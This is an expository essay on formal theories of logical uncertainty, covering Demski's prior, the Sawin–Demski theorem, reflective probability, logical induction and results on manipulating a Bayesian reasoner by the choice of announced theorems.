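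Suppose the process has kept "for all x, B(x)". If it later draws "not B(3)", the process discards that sentence. "B(3)" can never contradict the kept sentences, so with probability 1 the process eventually draws and keeps it. More generally, for any sentence φ, the kept sentences are always consistent with φ or with not-φ, so the process eventually keeps one of the two.

P is therefore coherent. A valid sentence never contradicts anything, so it has probability 1. If φ and ψ are incompatible, the process can't keep both. It keeps "φ or ψ" exactly when it keeps one of them, because keeping the disjunction rules out keeping both negations, so P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

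No program can carry out the second step exactly, because no algorithm can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes the true prior as using a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program halts. Demski's algorithm replaces the oracle with a limited search. To estimate P(φ), it builds a theory by adding randomly drawn sentences. After each draw, it spends time t looking for a contradiction and removes the new sentence if it finds one. Once φ or not-φ remains in the theory after this check, the algorithm records which one, raises t by one and starts a new theory.

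The proportion of theories containing φ converges to P(φ). Every contradiction has a finite proof, so the chance of missing one falls towards 0 as t rises, while consistent theories are still generated at the same rate. The algorithm uses random draws, but a deterministic program could reach the same limit by adding up the probabilities of ever longer sequences of draws.

### What the random theories cannot learn

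The process can draw any consistent sentence φ first, so P(φ) is at least G(φ). The same argument covers theories with infinitely many axioms. Demski's language has unlimited predicates, and with some extra ones a single sentence can imply all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic as a whole has positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property uniform non-dogmatism and know of no earlier formal statement of it than Demski's.

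But the same open-mindedness rules out Gaifman's condition. By the completeness theorem, every consistent sentence has a model, so Demski's prior satisfies the strong Cournot condition, which Hutter and colleagues showed to conflict with Gaifman's. The effect on learning is easy to calculate. Let L be "for all x, B(x)", and let K be the sentence

B(0), and whenever x has B so does S(x), and something lacks B.

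K is consistent, so it has some positive probability q. It implies B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, but it contradicts L. After a reasoner has verified the first n instances, whose conjunction is Cₙ, the probability of L is at most 1 − q/P(Cₙ). This is never more than 1 − q, however many instances the reasoner verifies.

The induction axiom for B rules out K but doesn't solve the problem, because we can replace K with "B is true of exactly the numbers that do not code a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano arithmetic, and some number does code one". This sentence is consistent with Peano arithmetic, including induction for B, and together they prove every instance B(n).

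Demski acknowledges that instances do not drive the probability of a generalisation to 1, which he writes "fits with the semantics of first-order logic" but seems undesirable in other cases. He is more hopeful about the approximations. If a law has a proof too long to find in time t, the algorithm treats it like an unprovable law, and Demski expects its probability to rise as instances accumulate. He adds that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation.

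### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Gaifman's condition makes a reasoner certain of every true arithmetic sentence, and no program can approximate that. A weaker condition would require certainty only about the true Π1 sentences, whose instances a machine can check one by one. A reasoner that met it would still come to accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Will Sawin and Demski showed at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 that this compromise has a serious drawback. If a coherent, approximable assignment gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, it gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence. MIRI released their report in December 2014.

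The proof starts with an arbitrary false Π2 sentence, "for all n there is an m with R(n, m)". Some number k is a counterexample, so "for all m, not R(k, m)" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. This Π1 sentence implies the negation of the Π2 sentence, so the Π2 sentence has probability 0.

Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence had positive probability. A Π2 sentence φ would then be true exactly when P(φ) > 0. Since the outputs pₜ(φ) converge to P(φ), P(φ) > 0 exactly when there are a positive fraction e and a stage s such that pₜ(φ) > e at every stage t after s. This condition has the form "there is … such that for all …", followed by a computable condition. Its negation is therefore Π2, and self-reference would give a Π2 sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. This contradiction shows that some true Π2 sentence has probability 0.

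A reasoner in this position could never recover by conditioning. If the assignment is coherent relative to all of Peano arithmetic, we can extend the argument to show that it cannot give every true Π1 sentence probability 1.

A stage is "settled" for a sentence if all later outputs stay within 1/8 of the output at that stage. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly when the output for D at its first settled stage is below 1/2. The outputs for D converge to P(D), so there is a first settled stage, s. "Stage s is settled" is a true Π1 sentence, so by assumption it has probability 1. Peano arithmetic can prove by calculation what the output at stage s is and that no earlier stage is settled. Together these facts decide D, so P(D) is 1 if the output at s is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. But P(D) must also lie within 1/8 of that output, which is a contradiction.

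Any approximable prior that is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic must therefore give some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1, however long the program runs. Demski's prior, conditioned on Peano arithmetic, gives a probability below 1 to the sentence expressing the theory's consistency, because the negation of that sentence is consistent with the axioms and so keeps positive probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's report as showing that the 2013 prior has no computable approximation. If we could approximate that prior, we could also approximate the assignment we get by conditioning it on the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, by dividing one sequence of outputs by another. But by Gaifman's condition, the conditioned assignment gives probability 1 to every true Π1 and Π2 sentence, and the Sawin–Demski theorem shows that no approximable assignment does this. Tarski's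 theorem would have been enough to show that the prior can't be approximated, because any approximable assignment can be defined in arithmetic. The Sawin–Demski theorem adds that restricting Gaifman's condition to the simplest universal sentences does not make approximation possible.

Participants in an online discussion asked whether the theorem was a special case of Gaifman and Snir's result about T, and tentatively answered "probably not". One pointed out that Gaifman and Snir consider only priors that are already certain of all arithmetic truths, whereas Sawin and Demski's theorem is about computable approximations to probabilities of arithmetic sentences. That seems right. Both proofs turn a hypothesis's positive probability into an impossible definition of truth, but the hypothesis that gets probability 0 is about an empirical predicate in Gaifman and Snir's result and is a sentence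 of pure arithmetic in Sawin and Demski's.

### A reasoner who can describe their own probabilities

Paul Christiano's 2013 work addressed a different problem: whether a sufficiently expressive language could contain a symbol for its own probabilities, given that, by Tarski's theorem, it cannot contain its own truth predicate. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes how he brought the idea to a MIRI workshop with Marcello Herreshoff, Mihaly Barasz and the post's author. They spent a week proving that successive versions could not work, and reached a promising one a day after the workshop should have ended. MIRI was interested because it was studying how an AI system could trust a successor that uses the same mathematics.

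Christiano and his colleagues keep coherence, so P still comes from a measure over models. They add a reflection principle: if P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b".

If a sentence G is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.3, then P(G) must be exactly 0.3. If P(G) were higher, the reasoner would be certain of this and would give G probability 0. If it were lower, they would likewise give G probability 1. For any rational bounds on either side of 0.3, such as 0.2999 and 0.3001, the reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between them. But they give probability 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3, and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more.

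*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof that such assignments exist. For each coherent P, we take the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement of the form "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b" that is true of P. These sets are convex and nonempty, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a P that belongs to its own set. This P therefore gives probability 1 to every such statement that is true of itself. But it cannot give probability 1 to the general principle that it always describes itself correctly, because that leads to a contradiction.

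The reflection principle is incompatible with Gaifman's condition if the background theory includes ordinary facts about numbers. One such fact is that if the probability of G is below 0.3, it is below 0.3 − 1/n for some n. The sentence "there is an n such that the probability of G is below 0.3 − 1/n" therefore has probability 0.3. But each instance with a specific n has probability 0, because the reasoner is certain that the probability of G is above 0.3 − 1/n. Gaifman's condition would then require the sentence to have probability 0. Its probability of 0.3 comes entirely from nonstandard models, in which the probability of G is below 0.3 but by less than 1/n for every standard n.

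The fixed-point proof also does not show how to compute P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later described an approximable version. Its construction hides the behaviour of the approximating program so that the background theory cannot rule out any finite set of behaviours. The theory can therefore prove little about this assignment beyond what holds for coherent assignments in general, which weakens the assignment's main potential use.

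### Relaxing coherence

An approximable prior can still be of little use for a decision that must be made now. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claims that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on the same input. An approximation could give both claims probability 1 until the program finishes and still be coherent in the limit.

In his 2014 report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, Christiano proposed a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to first-order sentences and updates them on observations. According to MIRI's announcement, the main technical difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences or correct updating. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the approach as requiring P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) only once the reasoner has proved that φ implies ψ. Before calculating a digit of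 π, the reasoner can therefore give each possible value a probability of 1/10, which coherence forbids.

Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. For instance, a calculator's display could be evidence about a product that nobody has worked out by hand.

The reasoner still assigns probabilities to sentences, as in Gaifman's programme, but obeys only the logical constraints they have discovered. Giving up logical omniscience does not restore Gaifman's condition. If the probabilities converge to an assignment that is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic, that limit is approximable, so it must still assign some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also object that suspending a rule until a proof is found leaves open what probabilities the reasoner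 should assign while they suspect a connection between two sentences but have not proved it.

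## Logical induction and updating on proofs

An approximable prior can be coherent in the limit and still give absurd probabilities until a proof is found. Researchers at MIRI therefore looked for conditions on what a reasoner believes before it has a proof.

### Guessing ahead of the proof

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, start from numbers whose first digits are probably too hard to compute. Let 3↑¹k be 3^k. For each larger n, 3↑ⁿ1 is 3, and we get 3↑ⁿk by applying 3↑ⁿ⁻¹ to 3↑ⁿ(k − 1). So 3↑²3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑³3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which gives the digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). If there is no time to calculate, a sensible probability for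 "the first digit of 3↑³3 is 1" is therefore log₁₀2, or about 0.301.

A reasoner with limited computing time passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" tends to log₁₀2 as n grows. A program could pass with a built-in answer, so the generalised test covers every easily recognised class of decidable sentences that looks random to fast programs. A class looks random in this sense if there are a fixed frequency p and a constant c such that, whenever a fast program of K bits picks out sentences from the class, the proportion of truths among the first m it picks is within cK√(log log m)/√m of p. To pass, the reasoner's probabilities for the sentences in each such class must tend to that class's p.

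The algorithm that passes this test searches for a simple reference class that contains the sentence in question, and then for subclasses in which the frequency of truth is noticeably different. If 30% of the sentences in a class are true, but 60% of the even-numbered ones are, then 0.3 is a poor guess for an even-numbered sentence. To conclude that the algorithm passes the original Benford test, one also has to assume that the digits of 3↑ⁿ3 look random in this sense.

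Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, take up the logical relations between sentences instead. They consider sequences whose nth sentence a program can write down in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. Let Mₙ(φ) be the approximation's output for φ at stage n. The approximation is inductively coherent if, for all such sequences:

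1. Mₙ of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever, for each n, it is provable that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

These conditions apply to the nth sentence at stage n, however long its proof. If every φₙ is a theorem, we can use a contradiction for both ψₙ and χₙ, and the third condition then makes Mₙ(φₙ) tend to 1. For example, suppose a program f always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but its running time grows enormously with its input. For large n, the reasoner must be nearly certain by stage n that f(n) is 0, 1 or 2, even though running f on n might take far longer. Coherence in the limit follows from applying the conditions to sequences that repeat the same sentence forever.

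To meet these conditions, the paper modifies Demski's process to draw random programs instead of random sentences. It reads each program's output as a possibly infinite list of sentences, and keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise, it discards the list. If some program of k bits prints the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each draw has at least a 1/2^k chance of adding the entire sequence at once. In the original process, each theorem had to be drawn separately, and long ones are rarely drawn. The computable version draws 2ⁿ programs at stage n, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and looks for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ.

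An inductively coherent reasoner need not give probability 1/10 to a distant digit of π being 7, and the Benford algorithm is not designed to obey the rules of probability in the limit.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* derives both kinds of foresight from a single condition on betting. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. On day n, anyone can buy or sell a share in φ for Pₙ(φ) dollars, and the share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems of some background theory, such as Peano arithmetic.

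A trader is a strategy for choosing each day's trades from the prices so far. On day n, the trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published by then true. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

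Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5, and by day n the shares are worth n/2 dollars more than they cost. A trader can also profit from shares in unprovable sentences. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and once the theorem appears they are worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment.

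A bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can still win some money from a logical inductor, but no polynomial-time trader whose possible losses are bounded can win an unlimited amount from it.

The number of shares a trader orders must vary continuously with the prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If discontinuous strategies were allowed, a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price of 50 cents or more, and so would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must order zero shares at some price in between.

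The logical induction algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders and makes a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget, scaling down trades that could lose more than the budget. It then combines the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of the kth trader with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day n, the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader's new trades gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any assignment of truth values. Such prices exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices. The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

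### The limiting prices

Three theorems describe what happens to the prices in the long run:

- **Convergence.** The price of every sentence tends to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price were below 0.4 and above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could keep buying one share low and selling it high.
- **Limit coherence.** P∞ is coherent relative to the background theory. Any lasting violation of the rules would allow a safe profit like the one on φ and ψ above.
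- **Non-dogmatism.** P∞(φ) is 0 only if the theory refutes φ, and 1 only if the theory proves φ.

To prove the third theorem, suppose that the theory doesn't refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader spends at most $1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. At every stage, some truth assignment that hasn't been ruled out makes φ true, and each share is worth $1 under that assignment, so the trader exploits the market.

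Garrabrant and colleagues trace the demand for a computable method of refining beliefs back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. They credit Gaifman with formalising coherence, and use his 1964 result to turn the limiting prices into a probability measure. They note that Demski's algorithm was already coherent in the limit. They trace non-dogmatism to Carnap, and cite Gaifman and Snir, and Hutter and colleagues, among those who later asked for it, although Hutter and colleagues asked for a weaker condition in 2013. The difference between the two conditions determines whether Gaifman's condition can hold.

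### Why the limit violates Gaifman's condition

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the limiting probabilities P∞ of a logical inductor over it violate Gaifman's condition. Let R(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from Peano arithmetic". Gaifman's condition requires the probability of "for all n, R(n)" to equal the limit of the probabilities of the finite conjunctions R(0) ∧ … ∧ R(n). Each R(n) is a theorem, because it is true and a calculation can check it. The finite conjunctions are therefore theorems too, so P∞ gives each of them probability 1, and the limit is 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic does not prove "for all n, R(n)", so by non-dogmatism P∞ gives this sentence a probability below 1.

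The missing probability belongs to the nonstandard models in which the consistency sentence is false. The proof of non-dogmatism shows why the market can't eliminate it. In that proof, a trader buys shares in "some n codes a proof of 0 = 1" at ever lower prices. These shares are worthless if the sentence is about the ordinary numbers. But the criterion counts their value in every assignment that the published theorems leave open, and no theorem of Peano arithmetic rules out the assignments that make this sentence true. The price must therefore stay above some positive number.

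The Cournot condition doesn't have this effect, because it requires positive probability only for sentences with a separating model. In the language of arithmetic, no such model satisfies both the axioms and "some n codes a proof of 0 = 1". Non-dogmatism in *Logical Induction* requires positive probability for every sentence that Peano arithmetic doesn't refute, which amounts to the strong Cournot condition relative to Peano arithmetic.

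Saving Gaifman's condition by valuing shares only according to what is true of the ordinary numbers would require the theorem prover to publish more than theorems, but no program can list all the true Π1 sentences without including false ones. Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom would raise its probability to 1, but the larger theory has its own consistency sentence, to which the same argument applies. Garrabrant and colleagues list Gaifman's condition among desirable properties but knowingly give it up, since no computable method that is coherent in the limit can meet it.

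The loss is smaller than it may seem. Like an inductively coherent reasoner, a logical inductor gives the nth theorem in a polynomial-time sequence a probability on day n that tends to 1 as n grows. In one such sequence, the nth theorem is "no proof of 0 = 1 from Peano arithmetic has fewer than 3↑ⁿ3 symbols". So, for large n, the reasoner is nearly certain on day n that no such proof exists, though it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

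### Updating on every instance

The forum question *How much is known about the "inference rules" of logical induction?* asks whether logical inductors follow two natural rules. The first is that observing an instance never makes a generalisation less likely. The second is that updating on all instances up to N makes the generalisation's probability approach 1 as N grows.

The second rule fails. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we condition each day's prices on one more sentence from a polynomial-time list, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the background theory plus the whole list. Let B be a new predicate with no special axioms, and let the list be B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on. A proof can use only finitely many of these premises, which leave open that B fails at some later number. "For all x, B(x)" therefore remains unprovable, and by non-dogmatism its probability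 tends to a limit below 1. The instances of an arithmetical property like R are theorems and already have limiting probability 1, so conditioning the limit on them changes nothing. If the law is provable, its probability tends to 1 even without the update.

The first rule holds for the limiting probabilities. If L is the law, P∞(L given B(n)) is P∞(L)/P∞(B(n)), which is at least P∞(L). The rule may fail on a particular day, because the prices may not yet be consistent with the logic of "and". The paper gives the example of a market where, on day 17, "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. The definition of conditional probability therefore caps it at 1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work, that the mechanism by which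 their logical inductor updates is "not very transparent".

### Misleading a Bayesian with true theorems

A Bayesian might prefer the more transparent method of fixing one computable prior and updating it by ordinary conditioning on each theorem when someone proves it. The prior can't be coherent relative to Peano arithmetic, but it can respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not" while treating each quantified sentence as an unanalysed unit.

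In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that an adversary can push such a reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence as low or as high as they like by choosing which true theorems to announce. Demski gives Scott Garrabrant most of the credit for the simplest version of the proof.

Let φ be a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. Suppose for simplicity that the prior gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with Peano arithmetic, and that a program computes its values exactly. The adversary first needs a theorem ψ whose probability given φ is at most 1/2. Demski shows that one exists, using the fact that no program can separate the theorems of Peano arithmetic from the sentences it refutes. We can also construct one by self-reference. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly when P(D given φ) is at most 1/2. If this probability is at most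 1/2, computing it proves D, and we take ψ to be D. If it is more than 1/2, computing it refutes D, and we take ψ to be not-D, whose probability given φ is below 1/2.

The adversary now announces "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is. This rules out the cases where φ is true and ψ is false, which make up at least half the probability of φ. It leaves all the cases where φ is false. The odds of φ therefore fall by at least half:

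P(φ and ψ) / P(not-φ) ≤ ½ × P(φ) / P(not-φ).

The updated prior is still computable, so the adversary can repeat the trick. If φ starts with probability 1/2, ten announcements lower it to at most 1/1025. The adversary can then do the same to not-φ, which raises the probability of φ again, and keep alternating forever. The trick also works on decidable sentences until someone proves or refutes them. Demski compares it to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a strange consequence of the axiom of choice that may make people doubt the axiom.

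Most theorem provers aren't malicious, and Demski worries more about reasoners misleading themselves by the order in which they look for proofs. One reader of the post suggested that a prover that always followed "φ implies ψ" with a matching consequence of not-φ might limit the swings in probability.

Garrabrant (2015) had earlier used the same halving step in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, without requiring the probabilities to be computable. He considers conditional probabilities given any consistent theory, including theories with infinitely many axioms. He starts from a sentence s that is neither provable nor refutable. For each of a series of new sentences r, he adds either "s implies r" or "s implies not-r" as an axiom, whichever lowers the probability of s more. The odds of s halve each time. Unless the reasoner was already dogmatic about s at the start, s has probability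 0 given all the added axioms together, even though they don't refute it.

A commenter on the post aptly called this "basically the opposite of the Gaifman condition". Garrabrant wants a reasoner to remain uncertain of anything that lacks a proof, even after infinitely many pieces of evidence, whereas Gaifman's condition requires the reasoner to become certain without a proof after infinitely many instances. Another commenter doubted that a reasoner should have to condition on theories whose axioms no program can list. That seems a fair reply to Garrabrant's theorem, but it doesn't answer Demski's adversary, who announces one computable theorem at a time.

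### Modelling the announcements

Someone who draws balls from a pit should reason differently if they learn that another person is choosing which balls to show them. The manipulated reasoner overlooks this kind of selection, because they condition on "φ implies ψ" being true and ignore how they came to hear of it. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that takes the announcements into account.

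The prior uses Demski's original process, except that it checks for contradictions using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Let μ(φ) be the probability that a single draw produces φ, where μ(φ) is positive for every sentence φ. Eisenstat interprets the resulting sequence as the order in which sentences are announced. When the nth announcement is ψ, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence is ψ" instead of just on ψ.

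This limits manipulation. Until the announcements settle φ, the next draw is φ with probability at least μ(φ) and not-φ with probability at least μ(not-φ), so the reasoner's probability for φ stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not-φ). If μ(φ) is 0.01 and μ(not-φ) is 0.005, no selection of theorems that leaves φ unsettled can move its probability below 0.01 or above 0.995. A program can compute these probabilities to any desired accuracy. They converge as the announcements continue, and the limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If these include all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else, the limit is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic.

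The model of the announcements is unrealistic, since it assumes that every sentence or its negation will eventually be announced, and a theorem prover will never announce an undecidable sentence. The results still hold, but 0.995 leaves an adversary a lot of room, and the bounds are even weaker for long sentences, which μ gives very little probability.

Eisenstat's prior also violates Gaifman's condition, because of the bound that protects it from manipulation. Under that bound, the probability of "some n codes a proof of 0 = 1" never falls below the sentence's positive value under μ, since no theorem refutes it. The probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent therefore stays below 1 even after every instance has been announced.

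### Practical objections

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its running time is enormous, and there is no computable bound on how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If φ is a theorem, the search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so for some margin we would eventually see a price outside that margin after the computed day. No program can decide provability in Peano arithmetic, so no such program exists.

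The criterion also doesn't constrain any finite stretch of prices. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its day 23 prices to zero. The theorems therefore give no assurance to someone who has to make a decision on day 23, and that person can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on the question that matters to them. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that the algorithm does no "thinking about what to think about". It suggests that a version with a limited subject matter and simpler traders might work in practice, but doesn't test this.

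Schwarz's 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience* raises a philosophical objection about what theories of this kind explain. It describes a chess player who knows how every piece moves but makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player would learn nothing new from an explanation, since they had the information but failed to put it together. Schwarz thinks that giving necessary truths probabilities below 1 models only the surface of such failures, and that a better theory would describe how people store and retrieve information.

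Schwarz doesn't discuss logical inductors, and part of the criticism doesn't apply to them, because their published theorems and time-limited traders at least distinguish between what follows from a reasoner's beliefs and what the reasoner has worked out. But a logical inductor works through every polynomial-time strategy in a fixed order, whatever the position on the board. It describes what a chess player's probabilities should eventually look like better than it explains why the player missed the checkmate.
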